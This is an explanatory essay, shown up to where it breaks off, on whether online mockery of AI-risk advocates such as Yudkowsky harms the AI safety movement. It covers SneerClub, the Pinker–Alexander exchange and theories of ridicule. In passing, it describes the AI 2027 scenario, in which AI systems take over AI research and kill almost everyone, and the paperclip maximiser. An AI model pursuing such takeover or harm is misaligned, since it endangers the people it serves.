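# Does hostile online ridicule of AI-risk advocates harm the AI safety movement?

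## The claim, the people involved and the kinds of hostility

AI-risk advocates are people who argue in public that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. People have mocked them online for well over a decade, often calling them "doomers", and much of the mockery has targeted the American researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Some who share his worry believe the mockery wears down people already working on the problem and keeps others from joining them. Others reply that ridicule is an ordinary tactic in public debate, or that the troubles of the advocates' communities have other causes.

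### Yudkowsky and the AI safety movement

Yudkowsky, born in 1979, dropped out of high school and taught himself. In 2000 he founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its researchers first looked for ways to design "friendly" AI, meaning systems whose goals would stay good for humans. By 2023 or 2024 they had concluded that human extinction was the default result of further AI development, and turned towards policy and public persuasion. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

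Sheon Han's *Rat Traps* traces Yudkowsky's following to Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of reasoning. Yudkowsky spun off the forum LessWrong from it in 2009, and new readers started with "The Sequences", his long series of essays on how to think. The people who gathered there became the rationalist community. Han cites a 2024 survey of readers of Astral Codex Ten, a leading rationalist blog, in which 35% described themselves as "liberal", 30% as "social democratic" and only about 20% as "libertarian". Outsiders tend to think of the community as mainly libertarian.

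Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, began with more ordinary questions, such as which charity achieves most per dollar. Some of its leaders were slow to take AI risk seriously. Holden Karnofsky, a prominent EA grantmaker, first thought it was a strange obsession of the rationalists, but later oversaw millions of dollars in grants to MIRI and similar groups. EA became an important source of money and staff for the AI safety movement, meaning the researchers, organisations, campaigners and online communities that work to reduce the risk.

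That movement now extends far beyond Yudkowsky's readers and includes street protesters, professional forecasters and employees of the AI companies. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads work at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Yet opponents still tend to argue with Yudkowsky. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that the safety community has no single text to answer, though it does have a central figure, so they responded to his book. A joke about Yudkowsky can therefore affect many people who have never met him and may not agree with him.

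### Who mocks them, and why

The most dedicated mockers belong to SneerClub, which began as a Reddit forum, an offshoot of another forum for laughing at bad philosophy. Its name comes from Yudkowsky, who once described "sneer clubs" as places where bullies congratulate each other on their hits. The moderators put his description in the sidebar as a joke. In *Not the critic who counts*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson lists the usual targets as rationalists, effective altruists, futurists, anyone who praises Silicon Valley, and Aaronson himself. He says members usually quote a sentence out of context and distort it to make the speaker look like a right-wing villain. Aaronson is not a neutral witness, and he announced in *De-sneering my life* that he had given up the forum "cold turkey".

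Members describe themselves differently. Many say they once enjoyed the rationalist blogs but left because of amateur scholarship presented with great confidence, or because of a tolerance for racist ideas. On AI, they object that nobody can derive the odds of extinction from data, so the numbers advocates quote are guesses. When stingpie (2025) commented on a sister forum outside Reddit, it had about 1,200 readers and a sidebar that read "This is sneer club, not debate club."

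Critics who focus on AI's present harms are a far larger and more varied group. Their main complaint is that warnings of catastrophe distract from those harms. The technology critic Paris Marx, whom Wennerberg quotes, calls the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that advertises the power of AI products and draws attention away from more mundane harms. An interview in the magazine WIRED, which Moskovitz (2026) reposted, makes the point by comparing AI to a bridge. When a bridge collapses, people ask who built it so badly, not why it decided to fall. Other critics attack the beliefs behind the warnings. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) explains that in 2023 the philosopher Émile P. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a family of seven ideologies that includes rationalism and effective altruism. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal,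 2026) calls the belief in coming superintelligence cult-like, but its first target is the companies that use this belief to sell shares. It treats advocates who fear superintelligence the same way as investors who want it, because both expect it to arrive.

Contempt of this kind can be casual. At a talk for Marx's new book, Wennerberg asked why existential-risk activists and opponents of data centres had so little to do with each other, and the audience laughed. One laugh from a friendly crowd at a critic's book event proves little, but people who say ridicule puts newcomers off have moments like this in mind.

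Technology accelerationists want AI built as fast as possible. Maréchal, who rejects their reasoning, summarizes it as the claim that if superintelligence could solve all of humanity's problems, then building it quickly is a moral duty. On that view, a person who urges delay is keeping humanity from the solution to its problems.

Political and industry opponents of regulation include some of these people and share much of their outlook, but they also allege a conspiracy. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Donald Trump, attributes the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Trump himself calls fear of an AI takeover a hoax. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets from the backlash of September 2026 and sorted them into nine lines of attack,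 including claims that EA is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. Johnston, a critic of the industry, traces much of the activity to accounts with ties to the White House, AI investors and their political groups, but also found busy commentators with no known ties, and a few on the left. Because Johnston searched for these attacks by keyword, the collection can show who made them, but not what share of all talk about AI they formed or how they affected the people targeted.

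These groups contradict each other. Marx thinks talk of doom helps to sell AI, while Sacks thinks it is a plot to stifle AI. An advocate can't escape mockery by conceding to one side, since the concession would please only that side.

### Criticism, ridicule and harassment

People on both sides of the argument often confuse four things. Criticism of an idea gives reasons to think it wrong, as Barnett and colleagues do when they object that no evidence could ever count against the story of doom. Ridicule of an idea makes it look laughable, with or without a reason. Trump did this when he promised to debunk the notion that "Robots will be marching into our Cities", as quoted in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). Ridicule of a person mocks the believer, for example for their voice, clothes or odd friends. Harassment is repeated or threatening conduct towards someone, such as threats, stalking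 or publishing their home address, and it need not involve a joke.

Evidence about one kind of hostility may not apply to another. A study of people who received death threats provides very little evidence about people who read a joke at their own expense, and an advocate who cites it to condemn such jokes is assuming that the two are comparable. A critic who responds to a complaint about stalking by defending satire also fails to distinguish between them.

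*AI Doomsday Scold Dismayed That People Keep Making Plans* (Eckleburg, 2026) is a useful test case. It is a mock news story, published on 21 September 2026 on a small humour site, Postcards from the Pug Bus, in which Yudkowsky is upset that people keep booking dinner tables. Eckleburg invents quotations for him. The fictional Yudkowsky hears that a Connecticut family has booked a Caribbean cruise for February and protests that there shouldn't be a February. He also despairs because somebody has asked a machine that may decide the fate of the species how much potato salad to make for twelve people.

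This article is mild ridicule of a person. Eckleburg names Yudkowsky, calls him a scold and invents silly statements for him, without arguing that he is wrong. But the jokes don't mock his looks, family or morals, and at least half of them are about everyone else, the people who hear that they may all die and buy a giant jar of mayonnaise. A reader who shares Yudkowsky's fears could laugh at those. The piece is far from harassment because it is a single article on a site that presents itself as satire, with no threat and no call to contact him.

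Other cases are harder to classify, partly because mockery can include an argument. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, asks readers to imagine that governments had ignored aviation experts and paid "oddball drone bloggers with creative facial hair" to study superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people. The facial hair is an insult, but the rest of the analogy makes a real objection, that money and authority have gone to speculation while experienced people who work on more likely accidents go without. Advocates also mix mockery with argument. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers Pinker's objections one at a time, but also accuses him of writing dishonourably about AI and regrets that the law forbids challenging him to a duel. In an earlier open letter, Pinker had denied making personal attacks and said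 that he had mainly contributed reasonable arguments.

Sometimes criticism really is about the person. The blogger omnizoid argued in a post that Yudkowsky is often, and confidently, badly wrong. Yudkowsky objected that the post made personal attacks before giving any evidence, which he considered a breach of basic intellectual conduct. *Contra Yudkowsky on epistemic conduct for author criticism* disagrees, arguing that such an opening would be unfair in an essay on whether animals are conscious, but that omnizoid was writing about whether to trust Yudkowsky. Han also writes about Yudkowsky, finding condescension and a "pontificating style" in his prose, and offers examples and some warm praise. None of the four headings quite covers this kind of sober criticism of a person's work.

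Ridicule is also harder to distinguish from harassment when many people take part. A dunk is a short public put-down made for an audience, often a quoted post with a mocking comment. One dunk is ridicule, but if a thousand strangers each post one on the same afternoon, the target's experience may be close to harassment, even though none of them has done anything repeatedly. This is usually called a pile-on, and it can happen without coordination.

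People disagree even about the word "sneering". It usually means mockery that invites people to dismiss someone without considering the argument. Aaronson holds that sneering is almost by definition the opposite of useful criticism. Eli Schiff, a commenter on Aaronson's post, answered that criticism need not be useful to its target, that sneering has a place just as satire does, and that the post itself could count as a sneer at the sneerers. Anyone measuring sneering will first have to choose a definition, and that choice could determine the result.

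### The claim in testable parts

"Ridicule harms the movement" bundles together at least four claims, each of which could be true while the others are false.

| Part of the claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ridicule distresses its targets | Targets' mood, sleep or anxiety worsens after a pile-on, compared with similar people who escaped one | Targets fare no worse, or were equally distressed beforehand |
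| Ridicule frightens onlookers | People who watch a colleague being mocked post less, or stop using their real names | Onlookers carry on as before, or speak up in defence |
| Ridicule deters newcomers | Sign-ups fall after bursts of mockery; people who stayed away name it as their reason | Sign-ups hold or rise; people who stayed away give other reasons |
| Ridicule changes who remains | Leavers are more sensitive to hostility than stayers, or come more often from under-represented groups | Leavers and stayers look alike, or people leave over pay and family |

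The last row describes a selection effect, in which the mix of members changes although no individual does. People could miss it if the movement keeps growing. If those who leave are the ones who most dislike conflict, the headcount may recover within months while the tone gets harsher and internal critics stop speaking up. That would hurt the movement's health, meaning members' wellbeing, willingness to stay, and ability to disagree openly and correct mistakes. It would also hurt inclusiveness, meaning whether people of different backgrounds and temperaments can join, speak and stay.

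Deterrence is probably the hardest part to test, because membership surveys don't include people who never joined. Their reasons would also be hard to separate. Han writes that in liberal or progressive circles, admitting to reading rationalist blogs can feel like a social misstep, and attributes this to the community's libertarian reputation and to members who take insidious thinkers seriously. Mockery may have spread that reputation or merely repeated what people already thought.

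The opposing claims need the same care. One is that ridicule is legitimate, which some defenders sum up as "ridicule as praxis". This is a value judgement, and evidence of distress could not refute it on its own, since a fair tactic can still hurt. Another is that ridicule has an effect, but a small one compared with everything else that moves people into or out of AI safety, such as salaries, news and AI progress. Researchers would need to estimate the size of the effect as well as its direction to test this. A bolder claim is that ridicule helps the movement by bringing attention or binding members together. If so, sign-ups or commitment should rise after a wave of ridicule.

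Finally, the harm may have causes other than ridicule. Brennan, in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs that formed inside the rationalist community, and outside ridicule did not create them. Some of the damage to the movement's image may also be self-inflicted. *please be serious*, a post on the EA community's forum, criticises Yudkowsky for accepting an offer of $10,000 to debate an anonymous "AI lab director", who interrupted, yelled and swore. Belief in a coming extinction is also frightening in itself. If these causes explained most of the harm, members who had never come across any mockery would be about as distressed, and as likely to leave, as those who had met plenty of it.

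No known study has made that comparison, or followed AI-risk advocates through a wave of ridicule and recorded who suffered, who went quiet and who left. A convincing study would need measurements from before the wave, a comparison group that wasn't mocked, and a way to reach people who considered joining but didn't. The nearest substitutes are experiments on strangers, records from other online communities and testimony from the people involved. Much depends on whether the hostility in each case is closer to a joke about potato salad or to a threat.

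## Whether ridicule is a legitimate way to argue

Whether ridicule is fair depends on how people ought to argue, which writers disputed long before anyone worried about AI. One of the best-known early defences of ridicule was about prophets of doom.

### Four defences of mockery

In 1706 and 1707 Protestant refugees from southern France, known as the French Prophets, fell into fits in London and announced that God's judgement was near. A court sent some of them to the pillory. The Earl of Shaftesbury, a philosopher, thought persecution would only make them more fervent. In *A Letter Concerning Enthusiasm* (1708) he preferred the puppet show at Bartholomew Fair that made fun of their convulsions.

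A year later, in *Sensus Communis*, Shaftesbury turned that preference into a principle. He argued that a truth should withstand every kind of scrutiny, including ridicule, and that people have some reason to suspect a doctrine if its believers can't bear to hear it laughed at. But he also held that a joke which fails under serious examination is false wit. And he was defending only the "liberty of the club", the teasing among friends who know each other well, so his argument gives little support to a dunk made for an audience of strangers.

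In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that the law should not restrain invective. He observed that people who complain of sarcasm and invective usually want to restrain them only when the target is the prevailing opinion, while someone who abuses an unpopular opinion is likely to be praised for honest zeal. A ban would therefore fall mainly on the weaker side, which already has to choose its words carefully to get a hearing. Mill still disapproved of invective. He thought it did most harm when used against the comparatively defenceless, and that its worst form was to brand opponents as bad or immoral people.

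It is hard to say which side of the AI argument Mill would have called the weaker one. When LessWrong opened in 2009, few people expected AI to cause a catastrophe, and anyone could laugh at those who did without consequence. By 2026 the president of the United States was calling the fear a hoax, while many AI researchers shared it. The answer also depends on the audience, since an advocate holds the unpopular view at a talk by Paris Marx but the popular one on LessWrong.

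Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, wrote "The Right to Ridicule" for the *New York Review of Books* in 2006, after a Danish newspaper's cartoons of Muhammad set off protests and violence. He argued that putting ridicule into polite language changes what it expresses, so a law that permitted only the polite version would suppress part of the message. He also argued that a democratic majority may fairly impose its laws on dissenters only if they had the chance to speak against those laws in their own way, including by mockery. He concluded that nobody, powerful or weak, has a right not to be insulted.

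Saul Alinsky, a community organiser in Chicago, defended ridicule as an effective tactic and made no claim about truth or rights. *Rules for Radicals* (1971) calls it the most potent weapon people have, because targets can hardly hit back and their anger helps the attacker. The book also advises organisers to pick a target and personalise it, since tenants can unite more easily against a named landlord than against the housing market. These tactics would work just as well against a landlord who was in the right. The same joke can serve to test a belief, as Shaftesbury proposed, or to beat an opponent, but only someone testing a belief has a reason to stop if the joke proves unfair.

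### Ridicule as praxis

"Ridicule as praxis" is the slogan of Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute. "Praxis" means theory put into practice. Bender and Hanna wrote *The AI Con* and host the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, named after a television comedy whose characters heckle bad films. On the podcast, they read out company announcements, papers and articles about AI, interrupting with objections and jokes.

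404 Media's interview with the pair, *Ridicule as Praxis (with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna)*, presents mockery as a way to keep the big technology companies' claims in check. The reasoning is roughly that an inflated claim works by impressing people, such as investors or a school board with a budget to spend. A patient rebuttal still makes the claim seem important, whereas people who have laughed at it are harder to impress. The podcast also offers relief. Bender opens episodes by promising catharsis, and a listener whose employer talks of nothing but AI may be glad to hear two academics laugh at it.

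Bender and Hanna mainly target companies and their promoters, but they also count people who fear superintelligence as part of the hype, because those people too assume that today's products are leading to superhuman machines. In April 2025 the podcast's hosts criticized *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and, in one of two endings, kill almost everyone. They treated it as science fiction and put "inane" in the episode's title.

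Most people would accept jokes about a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Jokes about the scenario's authors are equally fair if warnings of catastrophe are really company advertising. Ball takes that view in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describing the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a story the industry has imposed. Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. Alexander adds that the company leaders now giving warnings gave the same ones before they had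 companies, and in some cases before the industry existed.

This is strong evidence against the claim that companies invented the worry. They may still benefit from it, since a company can sincerely believe a warning that also makes its product sound powerful. A joke about Anthropic's marketing may therefore be fair even when the same joke about an unpaid campaigner isn't, so people who defend "ridicule as praxis" need to consider who is giving the warning.

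### What laughter leaves unsettled

The clergyman John Brown objected to Shaftesbury's theory in 1751, arguing that reason has to decide whether a belief is absurd before anyone can justly laugh at it. If so, ridicule only announces a conclusion reached by other means. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Why Do People Love to Hate Steven Pinker?* gives an extreme modern example. Detractors of Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, have called him "Peven Stinker", which the article concedes is "not exactly an argument".

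Better jokes do contain an argument. They usually take a belief to a conclusion so silly that nobody would accept it, a method called *reductio ad absurdum*. But this works only if the believer rejects the conclusion too. Pinker's chief example of a preposterous scenario is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and uses human bodies as raw material. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made the example famous, chose a trivial goal to show how a harmless instruction could end in disaster if a powerful system followed it without limit. Advocates already agree that the outcome would be ridiculous, but they think it could happen anyway. Laughing at the outcome therefore doesn't refute them, and a critic has to show which step of the story is wrong.

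Ridicule can also discredit strange ideas that are true. In 1920 a *New York Times* editorial mocked the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard for thinking that a rocket could work in a vacuum, with nothing to push against. The newspaper printed a correction in July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon. Shaftesbury came close to admitting this problem when he suggested that puppet shows mocking Jesus would have harmed early Christianity more than persecution did. He professed to be a Christian, so by his own account ridicule might have stopped a true religion.

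Ridicule also affects the people doing the arguing. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, which turns down a public debate, Pinker (2026) complains that such debates reduce a complex issue to two sides, select for "zingers and gotchas" and bring out the psychology of dominance. In the only one he ever did, Malcolm Gladwell opened by calling Pinker's hair effeminate, though Pinker's side won. These complaints all apply to mockery on social media too, where reposts take the place of the audience's vote.

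Mockery can alienate people who might have changed their minds, including onlookers who like the target. Its defenders answer that people who mock others online are often not trying to persuade the target. They may be venting or entertaining friends, and may be satisfied if they annoy 99 strangers and make one good friend. That reply is reasonable for someone who only wants company, but weaker for a critic who wants laws on AI and will need some of those strangers' votes. Experiments are needed to find out whether ridicule wins or loses those votes.

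### LessWrong's argument about sneering

Yudkowsky's community has never agreed on a rule about ridicule. One LessWrong moderator prefers open aggression to passive aggression and thinks sneering is almost never appropriate, though "not literally never". The moderator also thinks that how much rudeness is acceptable depends on the exact kind, and that nobody can work out all the cases in advance.

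A longtime member objected that this gives the moderators far too much power. If scorn is acceptable only when a good enough argument backs it, somebody has to decide which arguments are good enough, and on LessWrong that means the moderators. The member argued that they would in effect be drawing up a list of correct opinions while praising the free marketplace of ideas. The member cited another forum, whose owner had delegated all moderation except deleting illegal material, and whose moderators had occasionally banned the owner. The LessWrong moderator answered that there was no such list, only a set of procedures, and that whoever controls a website's database will ultimately decide what is allowed there. The two had already spent hundreds of hours on the dispute.

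Mill's point about bans also applies on LessWrong, but with the sides reversed, because most regulars there take the risk of AI catastrophe seriously. A moderator is therefore more likely to notice scorn for that view than scorn for its critics. An even-handed rule would have to protect visitors who think the whole subject is nonsense, though regulars may find them the most irritating people on the site.

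In another exchange, members argued over whether anybody can dismiss an idea without sneering at it. One of them thought that exclusion hurts however politely people do it, and perhaps should. Any group with limited time has to ignore most of what it hears, but a member can dismiss an idea without derision by saying "we went through this last year, and here is the thread." The newcomer may still feel hurt, but they also get a reason and can come back if they find a mistake in it.

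### The exchange between Alexander and Pinker

The hardest case for these principles came in the autumn of 2026 and involved two men who admired each other. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Pinker (2021), in *A typical essay by Scott Alexander is deeper, better reasoned, better referenced*, had ranked Alexander's essays above 99% of opinion pieces in the mainstream press.

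They had disagreed about AI for years. Pinker expressed scepticism about doomsday scenarios in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). In 2022 both men took part in an email discussion about GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and Pinker was more struck by its blunders than by its abilities. His tone was sharper the next year. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces a passage in which he faults people who discuss AI as a threat to human existence for the "bad epistemic habit" of building long chains of reasoning on dubious assumptions. He adds that parts of the rationalist and EA communities share the habit, and that they "jumped the shark" when they moved from preventing malaria to filling the galaxy with simulated minds.

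In September 2026, people who warned about AI were facing a wave of hostile posts, and Pinker was also posting about AI. On 20 September, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done enough calling "us" paranoid and preposterous, and should defend his position in public against someone who would push back. In another post that day, Alexander accused him of saying, or boosting others who said, that people fear AI because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that they deserve to be laughed out of the room.

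Pinker's open letter appeared six days later. He compared the challenge to a duel and chose to fire into the ground. He apologised for any inadvertent offence, called Alexander's brilliance enviable, and denied ever having criticised him publicly or called him paranoid. He found the longer list of accusations puzzling. But he stood by calling most doom scenarios "preposterous", and said rationalists should know the difference between attacking an idea and attacking a person.

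Alexander replied on 6 October. He agreed that live debates are bad at finding the truth, but said that had never been his purpose. He had wanted to get Pinker on a stage, read Pinker's own words back to him, ask "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence and watch him squirm. He then turned to Pinker's arguments. Pinker had written that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep growing, and that any intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans. He added that in people, several kinds of animal and AI systems, ability at one mental task tends to go with ability at others, which would be odd if general intelligence didn't exist.

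Pinker wrote again on 23 November, at far greater length, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). The title comes from Tom Lehrer's comic song about nuclear war, and the first heading is Alexander's "Really? Really?" The piece opens with the grimmer ending of *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote, including the biological weapons and the drones that kill the survivors. Alexander has put the risk of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. Pinker remarks that this makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination.

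Four days later, Robbins (2026) scored the exchange in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire that imitates the novelist. Pinker wins by two and a half points to one, with one of his points awarded for dismissing Alexander's percentages as "moods with decimal points". Neither man dwells on how much they agree, but according to the piece both think that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. It adds that the public sees "a frightened man and a calm man" and has little idea what they are arguing about.

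The exchange fits the pattern Alinsky described. Alexander got angry and said so, which let Pinker appear the calm one. In other ways it went better than most arguments on social media, because each man eventually wrote thousands of words explaining his reasons. The insults helped produce those explanations, since Alexander might never have written his reply without them. But they also took up much of that reply, and there is no record of either man changing his mind.

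### Whether a joke can spare the believer

Pinker's defence rests on the distinction between ideas and people. He acknowledges using the word "preposterous", which can describe a scenario regardless of who believes it, but denies having described Alexander as "paranoid", a word for a person's state of mind. If that is accurate, he kept to the distinction in his own wording. But Alexander's complaint was about "us", and it also covered posts by others that Pinker had passed on. Someone who reposts a jibe about "unconventional lifestyles" has attacked people, even if he didn't write it. Pinker disputes the description of his conduct, and the two letters alone aren't enough to establish who is right.

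Pinker's 2023 passage doesn't fit neatly under either heading. A "bad epistemic habit" is a fault in reasoning, and he gave a reason for alleging it. But he attributed the habit to a community, which he mentioned overlaps with others, and a reader who belongs to that community could fairly conclude that the remark was about them.

A joke about an idea also reflects more on individuals when few people are associated with it. Millions of people read horoscopes, so an audience learns almost nothing about any one of them from a joke about astrology. *AI 2027* has five authors. When Pinker recites its ending for laughs, straight after naming Alexander as a co-author, the audience will draw a conclusion about Alexander whether or not Pinker states it. The same is true of any joke about the work Yudkowsky has spent his adult life on. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, Pinker's own detractors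 coined the word "Pinkering" for putting too sunny a gloss on world events. Anyone who uses the word to mock that optimism also mocks Pinker.

Some writers are better at mocking a claim without mocking the person who makes it. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, calls extinction scenarios absurd fantasies. He was responding to a television interview with Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic who had warned that humanity might not last five years. Few people were more closely identified with the warning that month, but Marcus does not mock Coxon. Before attacking the prediction, he defends Coxon against people who were spreading falsehoods about his career and calling him a Democratic operative without real evidence. He then says that some of what Coxon reports is true, some is speculative, and some is outside his expertise.

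*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) makes fun of a number. If the question of whether robots will kill everyone has too many strands to keep in one's head, Harford suggests, "why not just make up a number" and call it the probability of doom. The example is Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. Hubinger may not like the joke, but he can answer it by explaining where his number came from, which is not possible with a joke about someone's hair.

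Even people who believe in separating a person from their ideas find it hard to do when they are the target. *Steven Pinker*, a page of collected quotations, includes some of Alexander's earlier advice to readers who had lost respect for Pinker over "all that stupid stuff about AI". He told them to think of Pinker as a black box that sometimes produces ideas, and to judge each idea separately. In 2026, however, Alexander called Pinker's writing on AI dishonourable.

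### How the mocked forecasts turned out

If ridicule is a test of truth, mocked forecasts should have failed more often than others. Nobody has compiled a full list of mocked forecasts about AI, but some cases are documented.

The sceptics underestimated how capable AI would become. In 2022 Alexander and Pinker discussed failures that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had noticed in GPT-2 and GPT-3, which couldn't answer questions such as how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would get past such failures, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could answer the trophy question. In 2023 Pinker observed that AI systems couldn't yet work out that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and doubted that progress would be exponential. By the time of Alexander's letter,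 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had failed to answer for generations.

Alexander chose these examples to embarrass an opponent, so they aren't a fair sample of Pinker's judgement. They also concern sober doubts, expressed in emails and interviews, and a sober doubter can be just as wrong as a mocking one. They do show that people could learn little about GPT-3's successors from its mistakes, which were very funny. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Aaronson recalls that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities, but was still terrified of how powerful such systems might become.

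The best-known put-down of those years was "stochastic parrots", which Bender and three co-authors introduced in 2021 for systems that string words together by probability without grasping meaning. People can still argue about whether the systems grasp meaning, but the phrase misled anyone who relied on it to predict what they would be able to do.

*The Argument*, an outside index of Alexander's blog, preserves his account of a smaller case unrelated to AI. A paper had put firewood at almost a third of the American economy in 1830. Yudkowsky said that this didn't sound right, and people on Twitter mocked him as a smug amateur who hates experts. Someone then read the paper more closely and found that it had compared unlike things. Alexander is sympathetic to Yudkowsky, and one anecdote can't establish a pattern, but in this case people mistook a correct doubt for arrogance because of who expressed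 it.

Mockers have also had successes. The French Prophets foretold that a dead follower, Thomas Emes, would rise from his grave on 25 May 1708. A crowd came to watch, but he did not rise. Yudkowsky, aged about twenty, expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, and none came. It is too early to judge *AI 2027*. Pinker jokes that 2027 is only six weeks away, but the forecasters had thought that was the most likely year for AI to match human abilities. The passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030. By Shaftesbury's standard the joke is false wit, because it depends on confusing two dates. The line about Rubio meets that standard, because it reports Alexander's estimate correctly and makes a reader feel how high it is.

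None of the successful forecasts about AI's abilities proves that AI will cause a catastrophe, but they do make it harder to ridicule the forecasters as ignorant of the technology. People laugh at predictions that sound strange, and most of those predictions are false, so someone who laughs at all of them will usually be right but will miss the rare one that matters. When the prediction is extinction, a single miss outweighs any number of correct dismissals. A prediction doesn't deserve belief just because the disaster would be large, or all of London should have believed the French Prophets. But somebody has to check the reasoning behind it, and ridicule tends to make people feel that this has already been done.

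### A right, a fair tactic and a wise one

In his essay, Dworkin argued that newspapers had every right to print the Danish cartoons, but he also thought that most British and American papers had been right, on balance, not to reprint them. He saw no contradiction, because someone can have a right to do something and still have good reasons not to do it.

People clearly have the right to mock AI-risk advocates, just as the Danish newspaper had the right to publish its cartoons of Muhammad, even though they caused many Muslims real distress. Neither Dworkin nor Mill defends threats or stalking.

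A joke is fairer if it describes the target's view accurately, if the target has put that view before the public and if the target has the standing to reply. Pinker and Alexander have about equal standing, which makes their rudeness to each other easier to excuse than a famous professor's rudeness to a student would be. Jibes about someone's sex, hair or household are unfair on almost any account, since the person could not answer them by changing their argument. A pile-on can be unfair even if every joke in it is fair, because the target cannot reply to everyone.

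Whether ridicule is wise depends on what the mocker wants and how it affects people. Bender and Hanna want to make the companies look less impressive and cheer up their listeners, and they could do both while alienating every AI-risk advocate who hears them. A critic who wants governments to regulate AI has more to lose. If Robbins is right that even Pinker and Alexander agree on regulation, that critic will need the support of some of the people being mocked.

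## How ridicule could shrink, reshape or unite a movement

Social scientists have long studied ridicule of political movements. Some of their theories imply that ridicule drives members away, while others imply that it makes members more loyal or wins support for the movement's moderates. Nobody developed these theories with AI safety in mind, but each leads to a prediction that researchers could test in the AI safety movement.

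### Repression without force

Scholars of protest used "repression" mainly for government actions such as beating or jailing protesters. The sociologist Myra Marx Ferree (2004), in *Soft Repression*, thought this left out much of what women's movements face. Feminists often want to change how husbands, employers or newspapers behave, and these opponents usually have no power to arrest them. Ferree called the methods they use instead "soft repression" and divided them into ridicule, stigma and silencing.

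Ridicule makes people who raise a complaint look silly. Stigma attaches to the name of their group, so a woman who wants equal pay may start her argument with "I'm not a feminist, but". Silencing keeps the group's own account out of public discussion. This can happen even when the group is in the news, for example if a reporter covers a march but doesn't quote anyone who took part.

If Marx Ferree's theory holds for AI safety, ridicule should leave many people as worried as before but less willing to say so in public, or to use the movement's name when they do. Someone at an AI company might, for example, start a sentence with "I'm not a doomer, but". A survey that compared private opinions with public statements could detect this reluctance, but a count of members might not.

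It is less clear whether online mockery amounts to repression. Smithey and Kurtz, in *Nonviolent Strategy and Repression Management* (2018), quote Marx Ferree's test of whether people collectively use power "to limit and exclude ideas and identities from the public forum". A forum with 1,200 readers who laugh at rationalists has little power to exclude anyone. The posts of September 2026 fit the test better, if Johnston is right that many came from accounts with ties to the White House and AI investors. But the theory doesn't require famous targets or powerful individuals. *Keeping it private or making it political?* applies it to British volunteers who had helped refugees since 2015 and often felt that hostile remarks in daily life were meant to silence or ridicule them.

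There is more detailed evidence of how such pressure affects activists from Sweden, where after 2011 the government labelled four radical left-wing groups "violence-affirming extremists". For *The Consequences of Soft Repression* (2020), Jämte and Ellefsen interviewed activists from these groups and others close to them. The strongest effect they found was that individuals policed themselves. One man, who worked at a school that was supposed to counteract extremism, talked freely there about his housing campaign but feared losing his job if he named the organisation behind it. Many activists who laughed at the label with their group still worried about how it might affect them personally.

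The label also did more damage to the two peaceful groups than to the two militant ones. The peaceful groups had used violence in about 1% of their protests or fewer, and the militant groups in more than half. The label hurt the peaceful groups more because they recruited openly and needed strangers to think well of them. The militant groups recruited in secret, and some of their members were proud of the label. A member of one peaceful group feared that its new reputation would attract people who liked violence and put off everyone else.

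By analogy, mockery should hurt a campaign that recruits on the street more than a small research team that hires people its members already know. But the Swedish activists faced an official label, possible police surveillance and neo-Nazis who might come to their homes, all far more frightening than online mockery. Jämte and Ellefsen also interviewed people who had become activists, so the interviews can't show how many others stayed away. The interviews make it plausible that ridicule causes self-censorship, but they don't indicate how much.

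### Stigma by association

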